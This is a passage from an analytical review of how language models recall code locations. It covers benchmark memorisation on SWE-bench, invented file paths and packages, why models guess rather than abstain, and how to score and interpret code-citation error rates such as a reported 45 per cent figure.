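*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) let agents explore the code but changed the repository so that they couldn't rely on what they remembered of it. It reworded the issue, renamed the project's paths and symbols (the names of classes, functions and so on), reordered the code within files, and rewrote the code near the bug without changing what it did. It tested these changes separately and together. The new names were consistent throughout the repository. For example, Django's `QuerySet`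 could become `LedgerSuite`, and anything else with "Query" in its name would get "Ledger" instead. Software translated the new names in the agent's commands back into the real ones.

The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified problems that each model solved. The results for the disguised repositories are averages over three disguises.

| Change | GPT-5.1 (%) | GPT-5.4-mini (%) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash (%) |
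|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.6 | 46.8 | 72.8 |
| Issue reworded | 44.6 | 46.8 | 70.8 |
| Paths and symbols renamed | 37.2 | 40.4 | 66.8 |
| Code reordered within files | 43.0 | 43.4 | 72.0 |
| Code near the bug rewritten | 43.4 | 44.6 | 70.0 |
| All four | 36.2 | 35.6 | 66.8 |

Renaming lowered scores the most, by between 6 and 7.4 points for each model. Chen and colleagues also tested Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with all four changes, on the 300 problems with the strongest signs of memorisation. Its success rate fell from 56.7 to 42.3 per cent.

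The agents also took more actions. Renaming alone raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's average from 46 to 98. With all four changes, over 80 per cent of the extra actions went into exploring the repository rather than editing or testing code. In one Django problem, about methods with names like `get_FOO_display()`, the agent normally searched `django/db/models/` almost at once and finished in 37 actions. In the disguised repository, it needed 217 actions to produce the same fix.

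Lost memory may explain these results, but the disguised code could also be harder to understand, even for someone who has never seen Django. The name `QuerySet` roughly describes what the class does, while `LedgerSuite` is misleading. To check this, Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 SWE-rebench problems dating from after the model's release. It solved 17.27 per cent of them both with and without the disguise.

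But 17.27 per cent is only 19 problems. On SWE-bench Verified, the disguise reduced the number of problems GPT-5.4-mini solved by about a quarter. The same proportional loss on the newer problems would have been four or five, and chance could have hidden a drop that small. The difference in effort is more convincing, since the disguise increased the number of actions by 76 per cent on SWE-bench Verified and by only 8 per cent on the newer problems. Chen and colleagues add that, among the newer problems, effort rose more in old and widely used repositories, though they give no figures. The model can't have seen those problems in training, so this would suggest that it knew the projects.

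They found a smaller effect in a test that is closer to asking where a feature is implemented. Agents answered 144 questions about the code of three projects outside SWE-bench Verified (Conan, Reflex and Streamlink). Renaming lowered GPT-5.4-mini's average score from 70.4 to 66.4 out of 100. DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost only half a point, but it used 41 per cent more actions.

### Knowing the problem or knowing the project

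A model that names the right file may have memorized the particular issue and its fix, or it may have learned enough about the project to infer where the fix belongs. Only that broader knowledge would help with a new question, such as where Werkzeug matches a request to a URL rule.

Models clearly remember some problems. OpenAI's audit found that a model gave details of fixes that it could hardly have guessed, and Chen and colleagues found more such details when they tested models without access to the repository. They gave each model a problem's ID and revealed the issue one piece at a time, while human experts looked for correct details that the prompt hadn't supplied. Every model recalled something about more than 65 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. That includes cases where the model named only an affected file or symbol, which it could have inferred from knowing the project.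 In more than 18 per cent of the problems, the model recalled actual code from the fix or details of the tests, which is much stronger evidence of memory.

Models can also name files for problems they have never seen. Fattha and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to list the files that needed changing for 105 issues, using only the issue text. The issues came from Ansible, the book catalogue Open Library and the web browser qutebrowser. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and fall when a model misses files or adds wrong ones. The last column gives the scores for an ordinary keyword search of the actual code.

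| Issues | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ansible, 2020 | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Ansible, 2025 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Ansible, 2026 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Open Library, 2023–24 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| qutebrowser, 2020–21 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.45 |

Haiku did about as well on the 2026 issues as on those from 2020, even though its training data ends in July 2025. Sonnet scored highest on the 19 issues from 2026, although its training data ends in January 2026, before 16 of them. Sonnet did better from memory than a code search did on Ansible, but worse on Open Library and qutebrowser, which are probably less common in its training data.

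These comparisons don't rule out an effect from memorised fixes. The 2026 fixes involve fewer files, OpenAI's Codex wrote the issue texts for 2025 and 2026 with access to the fixes, and Haiku's score on the 2026 issues varied widely between runs. Fattha and colleagues say that their data can't separate familiarity with a project from memorised fixes. But the 2026 issues do show that a model can name some of the right files without having seen the problem during training. The model that Yanuganti and colleagues fine-tuned on questions and file paths is another example, since its fine-tuning included no bug reports.

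Wu and colleagues tested directly whether models had trained on the repositories. They gave a model the start of a passage that recurs in a project and checked whether it could supply a rare word that was hard to guess from the context. By this test, every closed model they analysed had seen all the repositories in SWE-bench Verified. When they removed the problems whose fixes were in the project's code at each model's cutoff, the success rates of the ten best leaderboard entries fell by 5 to 12 per cent of their original value. Among the best entries for each model, the relative drop was 42.5 per cent for a model from 2023 and 5.2 per cent for Doubao-Seed, from 2025, but it was still 9 to 10 per cent for GPT-5 and the Claude 4 models.

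Newer models therefore seem to depend less on having seen the fixed code. But the remaining problems weren't necessarily new to them, because a model can also learn a fix from its pull request, even if the maintainers later rewrote the code.

Even a model that has seen a fix can fail to find where it belongs. Wu and colleagues examined 30 problems that none of the ten best entries solved, although the fixes were probably in the training data. The most common reason for failure, in 16 cases, was that the model looked for the bug in the wrong place.

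A better test would keep the same projects but change the questions. For each file that a benchmark fix changes, researchers could ask about another function in the file that no benchmark problem mentions. A model that knows the project should answer these questions about as well as the original ones, while a model that only remembers the benchmark problems should do much worse. Issues filed after the model's training cutoff would also work, as long as the code they concern hadn't moved recently.

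### Wrong files and files that don't exist

None of the accuracy scores measures how often models invent paths, because a wrong answer may name a real file. In the Django problem about `get_FOO_display()`, the code to change was in `django/db/models/fields/__init__.py`, but `django/db/models/base.py` contained related code. A model that named `base.py` would get no credit, although the file exists. When each answer contains one path, the share of wrong answers is an upper limit on the share of invented paths. For o3, the limit is 24 per cent on SWE-bench Verified and 45 per cent on the seven other projects.

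A correct answer doesn't prove that the model remembered the path either. Of the 67 issues that Fattha and colleagues took unchanged from an existing benchmark, 18 name a file in the fix without its extension, such as `galaxy` or `winrm`. A model that knows how the project arranges its directories can work out the rest of the path. Liang and colleagues removed issues with paths and import statements for their second set of scores, but an issue that mentions only a module or class name could remain.

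Fattha and colleagues did count missing files. Of all the paths Haiku gave from memory, 36 per cent were source files that didn't exist at the time and that the fix didn't create. For Sonnet, it was 20 per cent. These totals include tests and changelog entries, which the prompt also asked for, and the models proposed many that didn't exist. Without those proposals, the shares rise to roughly half for Haiku and a quarter for Sonnet.

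Some of these paths may be out of date rather than invented, since Fattha and colleagues checked only the version of the project from just before each fix. Others may be nearly right. On Open Library and qutebrowser, the models often got the layout wrong, for example writing `catalog/...` instead of `openlibrary/catalog/...`. A strict check counts that as a missing file, but a programmer would quickly find the right one.

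The task also encouraged guessing. Most of the fixes changed several files and the prompt asked for all of them, so a model had to keep naming files after listing the ones it knew best. Haiku gave about seven paths per issue and Sonnet about five. A question about a single feature usually needs only one or two, so the same models might name fewer nonexistent files when answering one.

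## Why a model answers instead of saying it does not know

When Claude Haiku 4.5 had to name every file in a fix, it kept naming files, many of which didn't exist. It could have listed only the files it was fairly sure of and said that it didn't know the rest. Researchers call it abstention when a model declines to answer or admits that it doesn't know. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why abstention is rare. In pretraining, the long first stage of training on ordinary text, a model learns to produce statements like the ones it reads, even on subjects where it lacks the facts. Developers then tune the model and compare it with other models, mostly on tests that give no credit for "I don't know".

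### Errors that come from imitating text

Kalai and colleagues compare writing with an easier task, telling valid statements from plausible errors. Suppose that every plausible statement on a subject belongs either to a set $\mathcal{V}$ of valid statements or to a set $\mathcal{E}$ of errors. A test of the easier task mixes valid statements from the training text with an equal number of random errors. A language model can take this test through its probabilities, accepting a statement if it gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$ and rejecting it otherwise. If the model gets a share $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ of the test wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), then the share of errors in its own writing has a lower limit:

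$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

Here $\delta$ measures how far the model's probabilities are from matching the training text. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the share of the training text those statements make up. Pretraining tends to keep $\delta$ small, because a model with a large $\delta$ could lower its loss just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

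The proof tracks how the model distributes its probability. Each error that the model wrongly accepts has a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so the share of errors it accepts can't exceed the total probability it gives them. The valid statements it wrongly rejects make up some share of the training text, and the model must give the same share of its probability, to within $\delta$, to rejected statements. Valid statements can account for at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ of that probability, and the rest goes to errors. The factor of two appears because each kind of statement makes up only half of the test.

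The limit is low for anything with a learnable pattern, such as spelling. It is high for facts that no pattern predicts, such as birthdays, and for these Kalai and colleagues prove a second bound. They assume that each question has one correct answer, which is random and unrelated to the answers to other questions, and that there is only one way to write it. They also assume that the training text contains no errors, that its questions come from the same distribution as the users' questions, and that "I don't know" is always a valid reply. With $N$ training examples, the following holds with a probability of at least 99 per cent:

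$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \delta - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}}$$

The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once, divided by $N$, and $m$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. A model may well memorise a fact it has seen only once, but singletons matter because, if many facts appear once in a sample, many others probably don't appear at all. This idea goes back to Alan Turing. A calibrated model abstains on those missing facts only about as often as the training text does, and it guesses the rest.

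Suppose the questions are about where functions start in files of 2,000 lines, a fifth of the training examples are singletons, $N$ is 100 million and $\delta$ is one percentage point. The limit is then 20 − 1 − 0.1 − 1.5, or about 17 per cent. With only a million examples, the last term grows to 12 points and the limit falls to 7 per cent.

The line numbers where functions start come fairly close to meeting the assumptions, since nothing about a function's purpose suggests its line number. But one edit moves many functions in a file together, so their positions aren't independent. The right number also changes between versions, so the training text contains outdated answers. Kalai and colleagues expect errors in the training text to raise the error rate further. File paths fit the assumptions less well, because naming conventions make many of them predictable.

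Kalai and Vempala, two of the paper's four researchers, had proved an earlier version of the result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which did not include questions or abstention. According to the 2025 paper, the bounds constrain only a model that still imitates its training text, so hallucinations are not inevitable, contrary to what other writers have concluded. A program that looked up answers in a database and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate, but "I don't know" would appear far more often in its answers than in ordinary text. After pretraining, developers can therefore teach a model to abstain, if they have a reason to.

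### When a guess is worth making

Many tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for saying "I don't know", so a model with any chance of being right does better by guessing. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found this kind of scoring in nine, including SWE-bench.

They propose that tests state a confidence threshold $t$ in the instructions and take away $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A model whose answer has a probability $p$ of being right can then expect to score

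$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This exceeds zero, the score for abstaining, only if $p > t$. The table applies the rule to a model that is 85 per cent sure of a file path but only 20 per cent sure of the line range.

| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score for the path | Expected score for the line range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.70 | −0.60 |
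| 0.75 | 3 | 0.40 | −2.20 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −0.50 | −7.00 |

(The paper gives a cost of 2 for the threshold of 0.75, but its formula gives 3.)

The range is worth giving only if the penalty for a wrong one is less than a quarter of a point. At thresholds of 0.5 and 0.75, the best answer is the path without line numbers. A user can set the threshold the same way. If a correct range saves a minute of searching and a wrong one wastes three, the penalty is 3, and the model should give a range only when it is more than 75 per cent sure.

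Kalai and colleagues argue that mainstream benchmarks like SWE-bench need to penalise hallucination, because the few tests that already do so can't outweigh all the others. They accept that any threshold is arbitrary, but argue that a model can adapt to whatever threshold the instructions state, whereas a hidden penalty forces developers to guess how cautious the model should be. They also concede that "right", "wrong" and "I don't know" are crude categories, since an answer can be slightly wrong or express doubt in other ways. This matters a lot for line numbers, because a range that is two lines off is still useful.

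The argument shows that there is an incentive but doesn't measure its effect. To measure the effect, researchers would have to train the same model under each scoring rule and compare how often each version abstains.

### How a familiar name can prevent a refusal

Models carry some information about what they know. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for it in two small versions of Google's Gemma 2 and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong.

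They then used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many components, of which only a few are active at once. Some components were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. The component for known names responded to "Michael Jordan" and the film title "12 Angry Men", while the component for unknown names responded to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

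These components also affect whether the model answers. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the "unknown" component in the smallest Gemma model, it refused nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. When they removed that component from the weights, it refused much less often. Strengthening the "known" component reduced refusals slightly, and in one example the model made up an answer about a fictitious player it had previously refused to discuss. The effects were weaker in the two larger models.

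In 2025, researchers traced a related mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The components that lead to a refusal seem to be active by default when a user asks a question, and a familiar name suppresses them. The model can therefore answer incorrectly when it recognises a name but lacks the requested fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous one that he didn't write. Weakening the components that respond to familiar names eventually made it decline to answer. The researchers had to use strong interventions, and some gave unexpected results, so this is only part of the explanation.

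Something similar may happen when a user asks about Werkzeug. The name appears often in the training text, so it could suppress a refusal even if the model barely remembers `matcher.py`. This is an inference, since neither study covered code. If it is right, a model will decline less often when asked about a rarely mentioned file in a famous library than about an equally unfamiliar file in an obscure one. Researchers could check this by asking about both kinds of file and comparing how often the model declines when its answer would have been wrong.

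### Requests that no code can satisfy

In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) tested whether models decline programming requests that have no valid solution. They wrote 270 such requests in six programming languages. Some are mathematically impossible, some involve a package or feature that doesn't exist, and the rest include misspelled package names and altered versions of classic problems. They added 91 similar requests that a programmer could fulfil, to detect models that refuse everything.

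Their definition of hallucination separates it from an ordinary bug. If a perfect debugger could repair the code while keeping the same libraries and claims, it has a bug. If the code depends on something that doesn't exist or can't be true, it is a hallucination. They classify each hallucination in three ways:

| What they classify | Categories |
|---|---|
| The kind of truth it violates | Absolute (a mathematical impossibility) or relative (a package that doesn't exist now but could later) |
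| Where it would show up | Code that can't be parsed, code that calls something nonexistent, or working code with a false description |
| How the model behaves | Confident invention, a warning followed by the code anyway, a silent switch to a different task, or an unusable answer |

They ran 17 open models, with 6.7 billion to 671 billion parameters, and had Claude Opus 4.6 judge the responses. Its verdicts matched human labels in 94 per cent of a sample of 138. The models hallucinated on 54 per cent of the impossible requests and refused 31 per cent. In the remaining 15 per cent, they gave a sound answer, for example by correcting a misspelled name. The models refused in only one of 1,547 responses to the possible requests, so they could have been much more cautious.

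One request asked how to load settings with the JavaScript package `dotenv-vault-lite`, which doesn't exist. Sixteen of the 17 models answered as if it did. The largest, DeepSeek-V3.2, supplied an install command, a list of options and a security tip. The invented name contains the name of a real and popular package, `dotenv`, so familiarity with part of a name might be enough to prevent a refusal. This is a guess, because Dasu and colleagues didn't look inside the models.

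Larger models were much better at recognising mathematical impossibilities, with hallucinations falling from 84 per cent for the smallest group to 32 per cent for the largest. For nonexistent packages and features, the rate fell only from 88 to 61 per cent. The smaller models ran in a compressed form, which may account for some of the difference. The rates also depended on what the request had invented:

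| What doesn't exist | All 17 models (%) | Five largest models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| JavaScript packages | 94 | 87 |
| Rust crates | 87 | 84 |
| C header files | 76 | 68 |
| Go modules | 63 | 50 |
| Python modules | 63 | 50 |
| Java features | 33 | 15 |

The header files are the closest to code citations, because a programmer includes a header by its path. One request named `openssl/rsa_fastfactor.h`, which follows the usual naming style but isn't part of the OpenSSL library. In these tests, however, the user supplied the false path, whereas a user who asks where Werkzeug matches requests doesn't supply one. The models wrote code for a nonexistent header, which suggests that they would also explain what `validator.py` does if asked, but the tests don't show how often they would invent that path themselves.

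Two thirds of the hallucinations came with no warning. In another 19 per cent, the answer included a warning that the requested item might not exist or the task might be impossible, but the model wrote the code anyway. The three models with the fewest hallucinations gave such warnings in 29 per cent of their hallucinations, compared with 4 per cent for the two oldest models. Some models therefore seem to detect the problem before they learn to withhold the code. All 17 models tested have open weights, so the leading commercial models may behave differently.

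### Current models when wrong answers cost points

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs a closed-book test that penalises wrong answers. As Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe it, the test originally had 6,000 questions in six fields, including software engineering. The prompt asks for the answer alone, but tells the model to make it clear if it doesn't know, because that is better than a wrong answer. If $c$ answers are correct, $p$ partly correct and $i$ incorrect, and the model abstains on $a$ questions, then

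$$\text{score} = 100 \cdot \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a} \qquad\qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

A wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50 per cent confident. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model didn't answer correctly. A model that answers 90 per cent of questions correctly and the rest incorrectly therefore has a hallucination rate of 100 per cent.

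In November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. A model that abstained on every question would have come fourth, but none of the models came close to doing that. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in the scoring and suggest that a later version could halve the penalty.

Scores have risen a great deal since then. Early in November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a version without the questions that had become too easy, had Gemini 4 Carbon in first place with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The published scores and rates also make it possible to work out roughly how two of these models reached their results:

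| Model | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Score if a wrong answer costs 0 | Costs 1 | Costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 68 | 46 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 59 | 54 | 45 |

Claude Fable answered more questions correctly than any other model. But it gave wrong answers to about 69 per cent of the questions it didn't get right, compared with 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon. Which model is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer, and Gemini scores higher once that penalty exceeds about half a point. A low hallucination rate doesn't show that a model can answer many questions correctly, though. On an earlier leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1 per cent, with only about a billion parameters.

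Results for software engineering vary by programming language. According to the news site Aigazine, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 56 on questions about Python, Gemini 3 Pro 34 and GPT-5.2 29. On JavaScript, Gemini 3 Pro led with 56. *ArtificialAnalysis benchmarks*, a post on the Julia programming language's forum, reports much higher top scores of 79 for Python and 80 for Julia. A Claude Opus model got the top Julia score, but the leading models' average was much lower for Julia, which programmers write about less. A score of 79 means that at least 79 per cent of the answers were right and at most about 10 per cent were wrong.

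Those figures probably make models look better at code citations than they are, because Jackson and colleagues generally excluded details that belong to one particular source, such as page numbers, and line numbers are much the same. The grading is as strict as it would be for a line number, though. One sample question asks which version of NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, introduced a certain option. The answer is 1.5.0, and "1.5" counts as wrong.

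The test also addresses part of Kalai and colleagues' complaint about mainstream benchmarks. In Artificial Analysis's index of overall ability, accuracy on the test's questions now counts for 10 per cent and a low hallucination rate counts for 5 per cent. If a model gets 60 per cent of the questions right and 10 per cent wrong, an extra guess raises its index score only if the guess has more than about a 65 per cent chance of being right. Most other tests in the index still give no credit for abstaining.

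### Prompts that demand a line range

A prompt can make it harder for a model to say it does not know by requiring a fixed answer format. Suppose the prompt says that every answer must end with a citation in the form `[file:start-end]`. Once the model has written `[werkzeug/routing/map.py:`, the next token is almost certain to be a digit, because digits follow a path and a colon in the requested format and in much of the training text, such as compiler messages. The format has no way to express "right file, lines unknown", so a model that follows it has to produce two numbers, even if it spreads its probability over hundreds of candidates.

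Models sometimes guess even when the prompt allows them not to answer. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond with the day and month if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, in January, June and July. All three were wrong because his birthday is in autumn. This was a single question to a model from 2024, and the prompt specified how to write the date but not how to decline.

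The AA-Omniscience prompt is more explicit, but models still respond to it very differently. Gemini 4 Argon gave wrong answers to 4 per cent of the questions it didn't get right, and Claude Fable to 69 per cent. The effect of the instruction evidently depends on how the developers trained the model. The results don't show how much the instruction helps any one model, because that would require running the same questions without it.

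Training a model to abstain when it lacks the knowledge may work better than instructing it to. *UniKnow* (2025) compared several ways of making models more reliable, and a model trained this way usually did best. A method that only got the model to produce "I don't know" responses was sometimes less reliable than a model trained always to answer.

The wording of the rest of the prompt may matter too. In Dasu and colleagues' test, models hallucinated on 64 per cent of requests for an example for internal documentation, but on only 44 per cent of those that began "Quick question". Each request appeared in only one wording, so differences between the requests may explain some of the gap, although the wordings ranked in the same order after an adjustment for the type of request. If the effect is real, software that automatically requires a citation for every answer may get more invented citations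 than a person who asks casually.

A better format would let the model give the path, function name and line range separately, and write "unknown" for any of them. The prompt could also set a threshold, such as giving line numbers only if the model is more than 75 per cent sure. That would work only if the model can judge its own confidence, and Kalai and colleagues leave open whether existing models can.

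A model that abstains more also loses some correct answers. *Know2Guess* (2026) tested small open models on questions they should answer and questions on which they should abstain. Llama 3 8B abstained on only 11 per cent of the questions where it should have. Qwen3-8B abstained on all of them, but also on 36 per cent of the questions it should have answered. The larger Mistral Small 3.2 distinguished the two kinds better, abstaining on 94 per cent of the questions where it should and only 4 per cent of those it should have answered.

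## How error rates are measured, and what the 45 per cent figure shows

A program can check most of a code citation, because the repository shows whether the file exists and what its lines contain. Only one study appears to have measured how often a model gets both paths and line numbers wrong when it answers from memory. Arafat asked GPT-4 30 questions about Flask and Werkzeug and reports that it hallucinated in 45 per cent of its answers. That figure is hard to interpret because Arafat says little about how many citations each answer contained or what counted as an error.

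### Choosing the questions

To measure an error rate, a researcher first has to choose a commit. Specifying only a month isn't precise enough, because Pallets released Werkzeug 2.3.5 on 7 June 2023 and 2.3.6 the next day. The researcher then downloads the files at that commit and records each file's path and length.

Measuring the error rate requires questions with known answers. Python's parser gives the first and last line of every function and class, so a short script can collect thousands of correct locations. The parser counts a function from its `def` line and leaves out any decorators above it (lines starting with `@` that modify the function). The scoring has to allow for this, or a citation that includes the decorators will seem to start too early.

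Some questions don't have a single function as their answer. The Decoder's *AI coding agents find the right file but miss the exact lines* describes how the developers of SWE-Explore, a test for coding agents, identified the relevant lines for 848 programming problems. Strong models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had solved each problem at least twice. The developers recorded which lines the models read in those runs, kept the passages that several runs shared, added some key passages in a separate check, and reviewed every region by hand. The method finds code that helped with a repair, which can include tests or calling code, and these wouldn't belong in an answer about where a feature is.

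The wording of a question affects its difficulty. In Arafat's full set of 180 questions, about 45 per cent ask about a particular function and the rest describe what the code does in ordinary words. A question that mentions `MethodNotAllowed` practically suggests a file called `exceptions.py`, so the two kinds should have separate results. Arafat also took some questions from GitHub discussions that contained a file path or line number. These are real questions from programmers, but a model may have read the discussion in training, and the line numbers in it may be out of date.

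The software that extracts citations from the answers has to recognise more than one format. Arafat's extractor looks for a path, a colon and two numbers joined by a hyphen, followed by a closing bracket. It would miss "`map.py` lines 492–664" and any citation of a single line. When Arafat gave six open models retrieved code, 28 per cent of the responses that broke the citation rules had a citation in the wrong format, and another 48 per cent had no citation. If a checker counts citations it fails to recognise as absent, a model with untidy formatting may seem to make very few errors.

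### Scoring a citation

Suppose a model cites lines $a$ to $b$ of file $f$, and the right answer is lines $s$ to $e$ of file $g$. Let $F$ be the set of all paths at the chosen commit and $n_f$ the number of lines in $f$. The path exists if $f \in F$, and the range fits in the file if

$$1 \le a \le b \le n_f$$

If $f$ and $g$ are the same file, the number of lines that the two ranges share is

$$o = \max\bigl(0,\ \min(b,e) - \max(a,s) + 1\bigr)$$

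and the distance from the right starting line is $d = a - s$, which is negative if the citation starts too early. If the files differ, $o$ is zero and $d$ has no meaning.

A single shared line is a weak standard, so it's better to compare the overlap with the total number of lines in either range:

$$J = \frac{o}{(b-a+1) + (e-s+1) - o}$$

This measure, called the Jaccard index, is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. The table shows the scores of four made-up citations for a function on lines 201–240 of `shop/cart.py`, an imaginary file of 600 lines.

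| Citation | Path exists | Range fits | Shared lines | $J$ | Distance from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `shop/cart.py`, 205–244 | Yes | Yes | 36 | 0.82 | 4 |
| `shop/cart.py`, 1–600 | Yes | Yes | 40 | 0.07 | −200 |
| `shop/cart.py`, 640–680 | Yes | No | 0 | 0 | 439 |
| `shop/validator.py`, 10–50 | No | – | – | – | – |

A reader who follows the first citation will see nearly all of the function. The second citation covers the whole function but doesn't help the reader find it. A rule that accepts any overlap would pass both. It would also pass some random guesses, since a random 40-line range in this file would overlap the function about 14 per cent of the time. Requiring $J$ to be at least 0.5 reduces that to about 5 per cent.

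The third citation ends 80 lines past the end of the file, but it starts 439 lines from the right place. The range that Code Llama cited in Arafat's example ends 186 lines past the end of the file. It could be much further from the right code, but Arafat doesn't give the lines needed to calculate the distance.

The last citation has no distance, so an average distance has to leave it out. A model that invents paths whenever it is unsure could have a better average than one that names the right file but guesses the line numbers. The average needs to appear next to the number of citations it covers.

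Many answers need more than one file. If $C$ is the set of files a model cites and $T$ the set of right files, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|C \cap T|}{|C|} \qquad\qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|C \cap T|}{|T|}$$

When the question is where Werkzeug matches a request, $T$ contains `map.py` and `matcher.py`. An answer that cites `map.py` and `validator.py` scores one half on both precision and recall. If it also cited `helpers.py`, which doesn't exist in that directory either, its precision would fall to a third but its recall wouldn't change. Precision matters more for a study of invented paths, but Yanuganti and colleagues measured only recall and exact matches, partly because their models rarely named more than three or four files.

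None of these measures covers what the answer says about the code. Dasu and colleagues asked MiniMax-M3, the model with the lowest hallucination rate in their test, how to use `@secure-io/sanitize`, a JavaScript package that doesn't exist. The model described it as a lightweight library from Microsoft. A false detail like this can persuade a reader not to check. A model could also give the right file and lines but explain the code wrongly, and only someone who reads the code would notice.

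### Counting answers or citations

A study can report the share of citations that are wrong or the share of answers that contain a wrong citation. If each citation is wrong with probability $c$, independently of the others, then an answer with $k$ citations contains at least one error with probability

$$1 - (1-c)^k$$

If the share of citations that are wrong, $c$, is 11 per cent, every answer has five citations, and errors are independent, then $1 - 0.89^5$, or 44 per cent, of answers contain at least one wrong citation. One researcher could report an error rate of 11 per cent and another 44 per cent for the same answers.

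Errors in one answer usually aren't independent. If an answer is based on the outdated belief that Werkzeug's routing code is all in one file, every citation in it may be wrong for that reason. If the citations in each answer were either all right or all wrong, the error rate per citation would equal the rate per answer. If no answer had more than one error, the rate per citation would be the rate per answer divided by $k$, the number of citations in each answer. For answers with five citations and an error rate of 44 per cent per answer, the rate per citation must therefore be between about 9 and 44 per cent.

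Arafat measures the accuracy of a system with retrieval by a much more lenient rule, which counts an answer as accurate if at least one of its citations is valid. By that rule, the model with an 11 per cent error rate and five independent citations per answer would be 99.998 per cent accurate, even though 44 per cent of its answers would contain an error. Comparing two systems is fair only if the same rule is used for both.

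Abstentions need a separate count. Suppose two models are each asked 100 questions. One answers them all and gets 40 wrong, while the other answers 50, gets 20 wrong and abstains on the rest. The second model makes half as many errors per question asked, but both models are wrong in 40 per cent of the answers they give. Publishing the numbers of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions lets readers calculate either rate.

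With code citations, a model can also abstain on part of the answer. If it gives a path but says it doesn't know the lines, it has attempted the path but not the range. An answer that simply leaves out the citation should be counted separately, because the model hasn't said that it doesn't know. Missing answers made GPT-5.4-mini look better than it was in Churilov's test of package names, and they could have the same effect in a test of code citations.

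### GPT-4's 14 bad answers

Arafat's paper dates from December 2025, but its closed-book test used ChatGPT with the November 2023 version of GPT-4. The 30 questions covered routing, exceptions, configuration and HTTP in version 3.0.0 of Flask and Werkzeug, and 22 of them needed more than one file. Arafat counted 14 answers with nonexistent files or with line ranges that were 50 to 200 lines off.

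14 out of 30 is 46.7 per cent. A rate of 45 per cent would mean 13 and a half answers, so the published figure is slightly wrong. The small number of questions matters much more. The Wilson interval estimates which underlying rates are compatible with a result. For a share $\hat p$ of $n$ answers, it runs between

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

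where $z$ is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. For 14 out of 30, the interval runs from about 30 to 64 per cent. It also assumes that the questions are independent. Arafat's questions are about two closely related libraries and probably return to the same few files, so the real uncertainty is larger. The interval says nothing about other libraries.

It's also unclear how many of the 14 bad answers contained an invented file. Arafat doesn't count invented files and misplaced lines separately, and names only `werkzeug/routing/validator.py` as an example from this test. The share of answers with an invented path could be anywhere from a few per cent to 47 per cent.

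The paper also lacks a clear rule for misplaced lines. Its general definition of hallucination covers claims that the retrieved code doesn't support and citations of locations that don't exist. Neither part of the definition applies here, because GPT-4 had no retrieved code in this test and a misplaced range still exists, so Arafat must have used some other standard.

That standard was probably lenient. Under a strict one, GPT-4 would have had to give the right line numbers from memory in all of the other 16 answers. More likely, Arafat overlooked smaller errors (the smallest mentioned is 50 lines) or some answers gave no line numbers. A strict count of misplaced ranges could well have produced a rate far above 47 per cent.

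The number of citations per answer is missing too. The next table shows what 14 bad answers out of 30 would imply if every answer had the same number of citations and the errors were independent.

| Citations in each answer | Share of citations that are wrong (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 47 |
| 2 | 27 |
| 3 | 19 |
| 5 | 12 |
| 10 | 6 |

Arafat's system averaged 5.2 citations per answer on the same questions. If GPT-4 gave as many, about one in nine of its citations was wrong. Treating 45 per cent as the chance that any given citation is wrong could therefore overestimate that chance by a factor of four.

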